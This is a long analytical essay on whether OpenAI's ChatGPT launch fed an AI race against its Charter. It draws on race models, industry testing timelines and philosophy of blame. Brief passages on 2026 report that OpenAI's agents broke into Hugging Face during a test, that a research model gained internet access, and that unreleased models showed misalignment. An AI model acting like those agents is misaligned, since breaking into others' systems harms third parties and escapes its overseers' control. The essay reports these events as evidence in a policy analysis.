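In one example, two teams with full enmity know each other's capabilities, which are 0.9 for the leader and 0.5 for the follower. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.4. The follower can beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1. Winning this way would carry a slightly more than 90% chance of disaster, but under full enmity the follower gets nothing if the leader wins, so it takes the gamble.

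The leader anticipates this and cuts its safety to 0.4, which is exactly the size of its lead. Its score rises to 0.5, and the follower could now match that only by abandoning every precaution, which would make a disaster certain and gain it nothing. So the leader wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

If the follower improves to 0.8, the lead shrinks to 0.1. The leader can then keep a safety level of only 0.1 without falling behind, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. The leader is as capable and conscientious as before, so the risk rises only because the follower has nearly caught up.

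When enmity is lower, the follower has more to lose by cutting safety to get ahead. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, it must cut its own safety to just under *s* minus the lead. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity. It therefore stays behind as long as *s* is no greater than the lead divided by *e*, so the leader can set its safety at that level, up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

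| Leader's lead | Full enmity (*e* = 1) | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |

These percentages depend on the assumption that a team gains as much from dropping a unit of safety as from adding a unit of capability. Nobody knows how the two gains actually compare, so the percentages are not forecasts, and the direction of the changes is more believable than their size.

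### How the launch could enter the model

A product launch could change the conditions of such a race by revealing capabilities, attracting new teams or narrowing the leader's lead. Armstrong and colleagues gave formulas for the average risk when each team's capability is random. With two teams, full enmity and capabilities drawn evenly at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67% if every team knows all the teams' capabilities. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%.

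In the race model, information does harm because a leader that can see a rival just behind it knows that taking precautions might make it lose the race. ChatGPT gave other laboratories information, but much of it was about how many people wanted a chatbot. The launch revealed less about what OpenAI could build, because developers could already test a similar language model through its API. The race model doesn't include customers, so demand could affect the race only indirectly, by persuading companies to spend more on catching up.

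New teams appeared after the launch. Musk started the AI company xAI in 2023, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). The timing doesn't show that ChatGPT prompted him, and he had been worried about Google's dominance for years. In the model, an extra team always increases the danger when either everyone or no one knows the teams' capabilities. When each team knows only its own capability, an extra team can sometimes reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took large risks.

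The launch could have widened or narrowed OpenAI's lead. Rivals that had been moving slowly might have sped up and narrowed the gap. But a successful product also brings in money, which OpenAI could have used to pull further ahead, and in the model a larger lead makes the leader safer. OpenAI's defenders can say that this is why the Charter contains a principle of technical leadership. That defense requires the lead to last until AGI, because a lead lost before then adds no safety.

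Critics can also use the model to make an argument that works even if the stop-and-assist commitment was the only conclusion OpenAI drew from its worry about races. Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging teams to merge, and OpenAI's commitment would likewise leave one fewer competitor. If only two teams are near AGI and one steps aside, the race ends and the other has no reason to skimp on safety. If five teams are near and one steps aside, the average risk falls only from 83% to 80%, not counting any help it gives the leader. OpenAI's promise therefore reduces risk much more in a small field than in a crowded one, and the size of the field at the end depends on what developers do years earlier. An organisation counting on this promise to prevent a disastrous race had a reason not to attract competitors.

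The model fits the end of a race much better than it fits 2022. The contest is for a single prize and ends when somebody wins it, but nobody won a final victory with ChatGPT. A disaster in the model is caused by the winning AI, and ChatGPT's limited abilities made it unlikely to cause one. Capabilities also stay fixed throughout the model, so a launch can only change the starting conditions.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams also can't release a weak system to learn how to make the next one safer, which is what OpenAI said it was doing. And the teams go straight to their final safety levels, without several years in which governments might pass laws or the companies might reach an agreement.

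The paper comes closest to describing a gradual race when it mentions a ratchet effect, in which each team lowers its precautions slightly in response to the others until none would gain by going further. Hurried product reviews in 2023 could lead to hurried AGI precautions later through this process. But Armstrong and colleagues calculated only where the process would stop, not how fast it would happen or whether anything could reverse it. To apply the model to ChatGPT, critics have to assume that precautions would keep falling steadily from chatbots to AGI.

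### Stuart Russell's testimony

The model's results depend heavily on enmity, which is likely to be high if the first developer to build AGI gets nearly everything. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the stakes in roughly those terms to a federal court in May 2026. Musk's side had hired him as an expert witness at $5,000 an hour. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, was suing it for allegedly betraying promises to remain a nonprofit.

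Russell testified that "whichever company develops AGI first would have a very big advantage," and he expected its lead over everyone else to grow. ABC News reported that he said this "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity. If he is right, even a developer that cares about safety may take a large risk rather than come second. PC Gamer's article on his testimony also mentions a figure at Google DeepMind who worried about being in a race they couldn't leave. If races are that hard to leave, it makes sense to worry about them before they start.

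Russell testified about the pressure on every AGI developer. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) pointed out that his role was not to examine OpenAI's corporate documents in detail or assess its safety policies, and that his testimony did not by itself show a breach of any founding commitment. His testimony also doesn't establish that ChatGPT made the pressure worse. If AGI is a winner-take-all prize, companies had a motive to race for it before November 2022, and they would have had one even if OpenAI had not released the chatbot.

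A later model from RAND, an American policy research organisation, supports the same caution. If it is right, incentives will favour acceleration until developers can coordinate on the basis of a shared understanding of the global risks. A launch could then start a race earlier or draw in more developers, but the motive to race would come from the rewards of winning.

The trial settled none of this. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Fortune (2026) reported that the jury made no ruling on the merits. The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Neither the verdict nor Russell's testimony is therefore a finding on whether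 OpenAI started a race.

### How much the warning would forbid

The main objection to the purpose-based reading is that it covers too much. If the warning applies to every early act that feeds competition, it applies to GPT-3, to the API and to most of OpenAI's published research. It may even apply to the founding of OpenAI, which gave Google a new competitor. According to ABC News, Musk testified that he had hoped to balance Google, whose money, computers and researchers no other AI developer could then match. The Charter also includes a principle of technical leadership, and OpenAI could hardly lead without prompting other laboratories to compete. The purpose-based reading is probably wrong if it makes the Charter forbid what OpenAI promised in it.

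Critics can reply that a warning may apply to an act without forbidding it. If a mother warns a babysitter about long naps, the baby still needs a nap, but the babysitter has a reason to think about when to end it. OpenAI's concern likewise gave it a reason to prefer ways of staying at the frontier that added less to competition, and to accept other ways only when it had enough to gain.

This seems to me the right answer, but it means that critics can't show OpenAI went against the Charter just by showing that the launch made a race more likely. They also have to show that OpenAI gave the danger too little weight, which requires comparing the launch with what else OpenAI could have done.

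A laboratory that keeps a model to itself, as DeepMind did with Sparrow, reveals fairly little to its rivals. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how, in April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but gave access only to selected technology partners. Anthropic limited access because the model could attack computer systems, not because it feared a race, and competitors must have learned a good deal from the system card. But the example shows that a company can do advanced work without offering the result to everyone. OpenAI was in a weaker position in 2022 because it had less to sell and large computing bills.

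ChatGPT looks fairly bad in such a comparison. The free website did little directly to keep OpenAI at the frontier of research, because the underlying model already existed, but it attracted a lot of attention from competitors. OpenAI wanted user feedback, but it could have gotten some from a limited trial like the one Google was running with LaMDA. The Charter also doesn't seem to have required OpenAI to be first with a free chatbot.

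Anyone who defends the launch by arguing that waiting might have achieved nothing is reasoning about the race, and so accepts that the Charter's warning applied. Another company could have launched a similar product a few months later with less care. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if safety measures fell behind, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept going. If that was also true in 2022, someone worried about races could have launched ChatGPT with a clear conscience.

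OpenAI's best reply is that it had to consider only the effects it could reasonably expect, and that these may have been small. Its staff's highest guess was 100,000 users in the first week, and a chatbot with that many users would probably not have alarmed Google. This reply is much weaker if, as in Willison's account, OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged. A company that hurries because a rival's chatbot might upstage it has already recognised that chatbots matter to its rivals, and it should expect them to hurry too.

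## Whether the launch left less time for safety precautions

OpenAI's defenders say ChatGPT brought AGI no closer, and its critics say the launch made other companies hurry. Both could be right, because "time for adequate safety precautions" could mean the weeks or months a company spends testing and correcting a model before releasing it, or the years left before AGI. The amount of safety work matters too, since extra time is of little use if nobody works on safety during it.

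The time left before AGI can shrink while the amount of safety work done in that time grows. Suppose AGI is 20 years away and 100 researchers are trying to make it safe. A boom then brings AGI forward by five years but attracts another 200 researchers. There is now a quarter less time, but researchers do 4,500 person-years of work instead of 2,000. This improves safety if the researchers can divide the work among themselves, but harms it if much of the work consists of watching how successive systems behave.

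### Google's "code red"

Google's reaction to ChatGPT is the best documented. Before the launch, Google had restricted public access to its chatbots. It announced one called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of an April 2023 *New York Times* article. In August 2022, it let the public try a limited version of LaMDA through a test app.

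Less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior executives, met to discuss the company's AI plans. In December Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red" and asked the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to help. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) described the company's whole agenda as changing within nine days. Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, had to persuade the council to give up its "customary caution" and told it to fast-track AI projects.

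By January, Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year, according to a slide presentation described in a *New York Times* report that Deccan Herald reprinted. The presentation included a "green lane" for quicker reviews and a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would accept. Google still prioritized accuracy and safety for a planned demonstration of chatbot search. For other products, it would try to curb toxic or false output rather than prevent it.

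Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Google scored its products on their readiness for release. In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible innovation group, told her staff that products still had to score 100% on child safety, but that 80% or 85% might be enough on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias.

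Google released Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, to some users on 21 March 2023, 111 days after ChatGPT's launch. Two of Gennai's reviewers had recommended blocking the release. According to people who spoke to the *New York Times*, she removed their recommendation and played down the risks they had described. Gennai replied that reviewers of an experiment were not supposed to decide whether it went ahead, and that she had added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders had made the decision. Some employees thought Google's checks were sufficient and Bard was safer than rival chatbots.

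Many of the people who described this change worked on AI ethics and had lost influence because of it, so they may have made it sound worse than it was. But the slides and the recording of Gennai describing Walker's meeting do not depend on their memories, and the timing is consistent with ChatGPT having prompted the change. Google's faster reviews have the strongest link to ChatGPT of all the changes after November 2022.

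Some of the caution Google gave up had little to do with safety. Employees told the *Washington Post* that fear of bad publicity had kept Google's best technology out of products (reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, 2023). A chatbot that gave one direct answer would also leave less space for advertisements. Timnit Gebru, whom Google had pushed out of its ethical AI team in 2020, thought the company had been slow because it had no business reason to risk its reputation, which changed after ChatGPT launched.

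Google might also have released a chatbot at about the same time even without ChatGPT. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, said the company had planned to release LaMDA fully at the end of 2022. If so, Bard came out almost three months after that planned release, and ChatGPT changed the conditions of the release more than its date. But this is one person's account, and it is hard to reconcile with Google declaring an emergency in December.

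### Microsoft, Meta and the advantage of going first

Microsoft put a chatbot into its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, but had started work on one much earlier. In about May 2022, ethicists and other employees raised concerns about a planned chatbot. That summer Satya Nadella, the chief executive, tried OpenAI's newest model and pushed every product team to adopt AI. In October, before ChatGPT's launch, Microsoft moved most members of its Ethics and Society team to other groups. It laid off the rest in March 2023, although its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said hundreds of employees were still working on ethics.

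ChatGPT therefore can't have caused Microsoft's decision to build the Bing chatbot, but its success probably added to the hurry. In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, told colleagues in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things they could fix later. He believed the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term just because it started first, and that the difference is sometimes "measured in weeks".

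Some of the later rush may be due to Bing rather than ChatGPT. Mollman (2023) reported that the speed of Microsoft's search launch caught Google off guard, and Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft took a chance by igniting the AI race*, credited Microsoft with starting the race. Google declared its code red two months before the new Bing appeared, so Bing can explain only what Google did from February onwards. Bing ran on OpenAI's technology, so OpenAI also contributed to that pressure through its partnership with Microsoft.

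The evidence about Meta is weaker. One employee told the *Washington Post* that colleagues had written memos urging the company to approve AI products faster. Meta had released a chatbot, Blenderbot, three months before ChatGPT. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said Blenderbot was boring "because it was made safe". Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, said the priority was still to make the right decisions.

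These companies chose their own responses and are answerable for them, but ChatGPT can still have been one of the causes.

The belief that Schillace expressed can shorten development even if every company would prefer to wait. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models this with two companies building the same kind of AI system. Each system gets better the longer its developer works on it, but profits are worth less the later they arrive, and the company that releases first gets more than half the market.

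Qi's equations give the release date once one chooses numbers for them. Suppose a system's quality after *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*), so it reaches 63% of its maximum after one year and 86% after two. Suppose also that companies discount future profits by 10% a year. The table shows when the first company would release its system.

| Share of the market for the first to release | Time before release | Quality at release |
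|---|---|---|
| No competitor | 29 months | 91% |
| 60% | 9 months | 51% |
| 80% | just over 2 months | 18% |

The number of months depends on the values chosen, which are only illustrative, but whatever the values, a company releases earlier the more it thinks it will gain by going first. ChatGPT could have led to earlier releases by changing what executives believed about that advantage. Within months of the launch, Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Bing on its devices, which would have made the advantage look large.

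Qi also assumes that extra development time makes a system safer, which isn't true if the company spends that time on things other than safety. Qi's model leaves out Google's fears about publicity and advertising, so it explains the hurry after ChatGPT better than the long wait before it.

### Testing time at OpenAI

OpenAI kept testing GPT-4, the successor to the models behind ChatGPT, for 15 weeks after ChatGPT came out, while Google was rushing and Microsoft was launching Bing. It released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 after six months of testing, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI gave "acceleration risk", the danger of speeding up a race, as one reason for taking so long. The testing began in mid-September 2022, about 11 weeks before ChatGPT came out, so the launch cannot explain why OpenAI started it. But the decision to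 continue testing is good evidence against the view that ChatGPT made everyone, including OpenAI, abandon caution at once.

However, OpenAI was still changing GPT-4 during those six months. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that OpenAI ran some exams on a non-final version from 23 February, so the final version must have been less than three weeks old at release. Early tests could still reveal a lot about the model's abilities, because GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exams before OpenAI trained it on human feedback and 74.0% afterwards. Its behaviour, such as its willingness to help with something dangerous, could change much more.

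OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024, was more hurried. The release was its first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing models for catastrophic risks. Testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week to meet the launch date, according to a July 2024 *Washington Post* report reprinted in the *Sun Journal*. "We basically failed at the process," one person said. OpenAI had invited employees to the launch party before the testing began.

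A member of OpenAI's preparedness team replied that a week had been enough for the tests, but agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it. The team had prepared with dry runs and had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. OpenAI also did safety work outside that week. It gave more than 100 outside testers access to versions of GPT-4o from early March until late June, and it held back some of the model's multimedia features after the May launch to continue this work.

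Days after that launch, Jan Leike resigned. He had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than today's. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, also described safety work being rushed to meet shipping dates. Their criticism is relevant to ChatGPT because it was OpenAI's main product and GPT-4o was going to power it. But they were describing how OpenAI ran its business in 2024, after many decisions since November 2022 that it could have made differently.

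In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to evaluate new models, including o3, a model designed to reason through problems step by step. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quoted one tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), eight people at OpenAI or among its outside testers described the short deadlines. They may have been worried because GPT-4's testers had discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. Chivers's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) reported the same cuts, but all these articles summarise the *Financial Times* and so count as one piece of evidence.

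OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke said that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient. This could be true, since a million test questions can be run on a model overnight, but automation doesn't help as much when testers don't yet know what to ask.

The two figures also measure different things, because the six months for GPT-4 included work to correct the model, while the days for o3 were how long some testers had with it. Testing time probably fell, but by less than the difference between the two figures.

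| Release | Reported testing or review | Link to ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Six months (The Decoder) | None at the start, since the work began 11 weeks earlier |
| Bard, March 2023 | Gennai removed reviewers' advice to block it (Communications Today) | Strong, though Bing added pressure |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week for catastrophic-risk tests (Sun Journal), outside testing from early March (OpenAI) | Indirect, because ChatGPT had become OpenAI's main business |
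| o3, April 2025 | Days for some testers (City AM) | Weak, because sources blamed newer competition from Meta, Google and xAI |

Also in April 2025, OpenAI changed the Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Even with these limits, the clause makes OpenAI's level of care depend partly on its rivals, as in a race. The clause's link to ChatGPT is weak, since OpenAI was worried about systems that other companies might release in 2025 or later.

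OpenAI also came under pressure from the companies it had alarmed. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" of his own after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important tests, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Delays Products Amid Competitive Pressure* reported that he was delaying other products to improve ChatGPT. This pressure can be traced to 2022, when ChatGPT prompted Google to speed up, though Google would probably have become a dangerous competitor anyway, perhaps later, because it already had the researchers, the computers and a strong reason to defend its search business.

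The critics have a good case about testing and review before the release of Google's first products, and a fair one about OpenAI's releases from 2024 onwards. Reporters have shown that reviewers and testers had less time, or less power to stop a release, but not how much of the change at OpenAI would have happened without ChatGPT.

### Government attention and safety work

OpenAI argued for releasing AI early because people and governments need time to adapt to it. Many started paying attention after ChatGPT launched. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and industry leaders signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in developing powerful AI. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT, and in April President Biden said companies had a responsibility to make sure their products were safe before releasing them.

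More lasting measures followed. That summer OpenAI, Google and other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety testing, and in October Biden issued an executive order on AI. In November 2023 the British government hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, identified by the amount of computation used in training, to test them against attacks and report serious incidents.

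ChatGPT contributed more to some of these measures than to others. Italy's ban applied to ChatGPT itself. The open letter came two weeks after GPT-4 and called for a pause on systems more powerful than that model, so GPT-4 was probably the immediate cause. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, long before the launch, although lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models later. The summit probably would not have taken place in 2023 if most politicians had never used a chatbot.

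The measures have also been weaker than the attention might suggest. OpenAI squeezed the GPT-4o evaluations into a week after it had made its White House commitments. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety requirements on developers of advanced AI. He signed its replacement, SB 53, in September 2025. As Qi pointed out, SB 53 requires companies to disclose information but not to test their models for quality.

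Even so, this evidence counts in OpenAI's favour. If a laboratory had built equally capable systems in private, governments would probably have acted later and known less. But the launch brought both public attention and commercial competition, and nobody has found a way to separate their effects.

The amount of safety work inside companies is harder to judge. Microsoft closed an ethics team, while OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 and disbanded it within a year. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaigning group, said in 2023 that people building AI outnumbered those working on safety by 30 to 1. A single ratio doesn't show whether that balance was improving or worsening, and even if the number of safety researchers grew, the number of people building AI could have grown faster.

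### Anthropic's pledge and the pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its chief scientist explained the decision by saying that stopping alone would help nobody if rivals kept going, which is close to a definition of a race. This is strong evidence that competition was making precautions harder to promise.

Anthropic's decision to drop the promise is weak evidence about ChatGPT. Anthropic adopted the policy containing the promise in September 2023, during the boom that followed the launch, so the boom led to both the promise and, later, the reason for dropping it. By 2026 Anthropic was responding to rivals with much more capable models and much more money. Even if ChatGPT started the race, many other people had kept it going for three years.

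Six months later, both companies showed that they could still slow down. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also shifting resources towards safety.

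Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in mid-August that Anthropic thought its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. But by early September, according to Fortune, Anthropic had paused some of its own training too. OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

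OpenAI said that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Work on products for customers continued. OpenAI did not give a total cost, but it estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI would not pass this cost on to customers. Experts consulted by Fortune estimated that the computing for investigating the break-in cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size but does not include the lost training time.

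In September 2026 Altman said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as The Free Press Journal reported, and OpenAI paused for a few weeks, which a company racing without restraint would not have done. Critics can reply that it paused only after its agents had attacked another company, while the Charter's concern was having time for precautions before something goes wrong. OpenAI admitted that it had not previously applied its monitoring to all the training runs in which models used tools.

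The pauses have little to do with ChatGPT directly, since a break-in and a configuration error in 2026 caused them. But they show that competition hasn't made slowing down impossible, at least for weeks at a time and after a serious scare.

They also suggest that the time between finishing a model and releasing it is becoming a less useful measure of a company's caution. OpenAI's agents did their damage before any release. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to another model after seeing failures that its pre-release tests had missed. Altman now wants companies to make the case for safety before major training runs, as well as review finished models. A company could therefore test a model for six months before releasing it and still take too little care while training it.

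Safety work has probably increased since 2022, because OpenAI has added monitoring and governments have begun testing models. It is much less certain that this work has grown as fast as the need for it. According to Axios, Altman said in August 2026 that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", which suggests that safety work is not comfortably ahead of the need.

### Time left before AGI

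Nobody has measured how much, if at all, ChatGPT sped up the arrival of AGI. Forecasters moved their dates earlier in the months after the launch, but they may just have learned that AGI was already closer than they had thought.

The best argument that the launch left less time for safety precautions is that ChatGPT attracted money and people to AI. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI celebrates 10 years of existence*, Google reassigned staff and resources to AI. More researchers with more computers should usually make faster progress. But some of this effort went into chatbots and search features, which may have taken people away from longer-term research.

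Much of the boom had also begun before November 2022. Researchers had left Google to found Character.AI, Cohere, Adept and other language model companies. You.com and Perplexity offered search engines with chatbots by January 2023. Image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion had caused great excitement earlier in 2022. With so many companies working on similar products, another popular chatbot would probably have appeared before long.

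Suppose that without ChatGPT another company would have set off the same rush six months later. Then the launch brought AGI forward by at most about six months, and probably by less, because computer chips would have kept improving in the meantime. Six months is about 7% of the time between the launch and AGI if AGI arrives in mid-2030, and less than 2% if it arrives in 2050. For comparison, OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 totaled 25 days and stopped only part of the work at one company.

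The limit does not hold if ChatGPT made the rush more intense as well as earlier. A cautious launch by Google, with a waiting list and a dull chatbot, might not have alarmed competitors, and the companies might have competed at a slower pace for years. Google's handling of Meena and LaMDA makes this possible, but Microsoft's plans for Bing make it less likely, because Nadella was already pushing every team to adopt AI in the summer of 2022. It is therefore plausible that the launch shortened the time before AGI by some months, but the evidence does not establish even that much.

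## The case that professed standards increase blame

ChatGPT's launch made Google hurry its reviews, and it may have done further harm. Critics often say that OpenAI deserves extra blame for such harm because it had warned about races. We can test this claim by imagining two laboratories in two otherwise identical worlds. Each releases the same free chatbot on the same day, and its rivals react in the same way. The outspoken laboratory published a warning about AI races four and a half years earlier, while the quiet one has never mentioned the subject.

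Suppose too that the launch was at least mildly wrong, since otherwise there may be nothing to blame either laboratory for. The harm is equal in the two worlds, so any extra blame has to come from the warning itself or from what it shows about the laboratory that wrote it. If the warning was a promise, the outspoken laboratory committed a second wrong by breaking it. If the warning only proves that the laboratory knew of the danger, it has lost an excuse but committed no second wrong.

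### A broken promise

Perhaps the outspoken laboratory gave its word. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), explained the duty to keep promises with a principle of fidelity. Suppose Ann tells Ben that she will drive him to hospital on Friday. The principle applies if Ann has intentionally led Ben to expect the lift, knows that he wants to be sure of it, and is trying to assure him, with good reason to think she has succeeded. It also requires that Ben knows what Ann believes and intends, that she means him to know it and knows that he does, and that he knows this too. Ann must then drive him unless he lets her off or she has some special justification for not going.

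Breaking a promise can wrong someone who never relied on it. Scanlon imagined a man whose embarrassing secret you have learned, and who asks you to promise not to tell anyone. He would have done nothing differently if you had refused, but you still wrong him if you promise and then tell. According to the lecture notes for Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023), Scanlon concluded that promises are distinctive because they provide assurance. If the laboratory's warning was a promise, a reader who would have acted the same without it could still have a complaint.

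Scanlon also proposed weaker principles for people who create expectations without promising anything. According to the same notes, these principles let you warn the other person that she is mistaken about what you intend, which isn't enough after a promise. So if the outspoken laboratory had only created an expectation, it could have put things right by announcing in good time that it no longer planned to worry about races, whereas if it had promised, it would have needed its audience's consent.

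It is hard to say what the laboratory promised, though. At most, a statement of concern leads people to expect that the laboratory will think about races when it makes large decisions, not that it will take a particular action. That could still be a promise, since a man can promise his wife that he will think about moving to Leeds. He breaks the promise if he never thinks about it, but not if he thinks about it and decides to stay.

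It is also unclear who could complain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we owe the duty to keep a promise only to the people we made it to, whereas we owe everyone the duty not to harm them. The laboratory addressed its warning to the whole world, and most of the world never read it. Employees who joined because of the warning have a stronger complaint, and so do any legislators the laboratory sent it to, as OpenAI did in 2018. Rival laboratories might have the strongest complaint if they moved slowly because they trusted the laboratory to do the same, since the launch would then have put them at a disadvantage.

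Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace reject Scanlon's account as circular. Ann's promise assures Ben because he thinks it binds her, but on Scanlon's account it binds her only if it assures him. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, defends Scanlon against this criticism, but objects that his theory wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises. A notorious liar seems to be an example, because nobody believes his assurances. Similarly, the theory implies that published promises would not bind a laboratory that everybody distrusted. If Scanlon is right, the promise answer depends partly on how much people trusted the laboratory when it made its commitments, and a good reputation makes it easier for the laboratory to wrong people.

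### Knowledge of the risk

The outspoken laboratory can't claim that it never considered the danger of a race, though the quiet laboratory might be able to. Similarly, a driver who hits a parked car in fog can't say that he didn't see it if he had just told his passenger to look out for it.

This matters because blame depends partly on what an agent knew or should have known (the epistemic condition). Lawyers similarly distinguish recklessness, which is knowingly taking a serious risk without good reason, from negligence, which is failing to notice a risk one should have noticed. Courts usually treat recklessness as worse. If the quiet laboratory failed to think about races, it was negligent at most, whereas the outspoken one may have been reckless.

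The philosophers Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman hold a much stricter view. Suppose a doctor harms a patient by giving him a drug without knowing that he is allergic to it. On their view, she is to blame for the harm only if she is to blame for her ignorance. If she didn't know because she hadn't read his notes, she is to blame for that only if she knew it was wrong not to read them, or is to blame for not knowing. To blame her at all, we must eventually trace the harm back to something she did, or failed to do, while knowing that it was wrong. Rosen concluded that we can rarely be confident that anyone is to blame for anything, because we can rarely be confident that such an act or omission occurred.

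The published warning shows that the outspoken laboratory knew about races, but this doesn't settle whether the strict view would blame it, because knowing that an act is risky is different from knowing that it is wrong. The laboratory's leaders may have remembered the warning, weighed the danger against the benefits, and sincerely decided that launching was right. The strict view would then excuse them, unless they had reached that decision through some earlier knowing wrong, such as not asking a colleague because they could guess what she would say. The warning makes such a wrong more plausible, because people who know of a danger have something to avoid asking about, but it doesn't show that one occurred.

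Many philosophers reject the strict view and think it is enough that the doctor should have known. That standard also puts more blame on the quiet laboratory, because a company full of AI researchers ought to wonder how its rivals will react when it offers a chatbot to the public. The outspoken laboratory would still be more to blame, but only to the extent that recklessness is worse than negligence.

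That difference disappears if the quiet laboratory's leaders were just as worried about races but didn't say so. The outspoken laboratory's warning then makes its blame easier to prove, but no greater. This is the main weakness of the knowledge answer. It explains why a warning is useful to critics, but it bases the extra blame on what a laboratory knew, and a laboratory can know the danger without publishing anything.

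Publishing a warning could still do more than record what a laboratory knows. If every employee can read a charter, decision-makers can't easily claim that they never saw its warning, even if most of the staff joined after it was written. A laboratory that has identified a danger in print has a particular reason to check for it, just as a school that has found asbestos in its walls has a reason to look at the plans before anyone drills. If it never asked whether its launch would feed a race, it ignored a question that it had already told itself to ask. A laboratory that published no warning may have made the same omission, but with less to remind it. In either case, critics need to know what the people who approved the launch were thinking, and for OpenAI that depends on evidence from before November 2022.

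### Hypocrisy

Many people would call the outspoken laboratory a hypocrite. In *Hypocrisy and Moral Seriousness* (1994), Roger Crisp and Christopher Cowton distinguished four kinds of hypocrisy. People are guilty of pretence when they make themselves out to be better than they are, and of blame when they criticise others for faults they share. Inconsistency is failing to live by a standard one has stated, even without meaning to deceive anyone. Complacency is being careful about small duties while ignoring large ones. Crisp and Cowton thought that all four involve a failure to take morality seriously.

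The outspoken laboratory did not criticise anyone in its warning, so it isn't guilty of hypocritical blame. Critics who allege pretence would need evidence that it didn't mean what it wrote. Inconsistency is easier to show, but adds little blame by itself. A smoker who tells his children never to start but keeps failing to quit is inconsistent, and most people feel sorry for him. Complacency may be the most interesting charge. It would apply to a laboratory that worked hard to stop its chatbot from being rude but never considered what its competitors would do.

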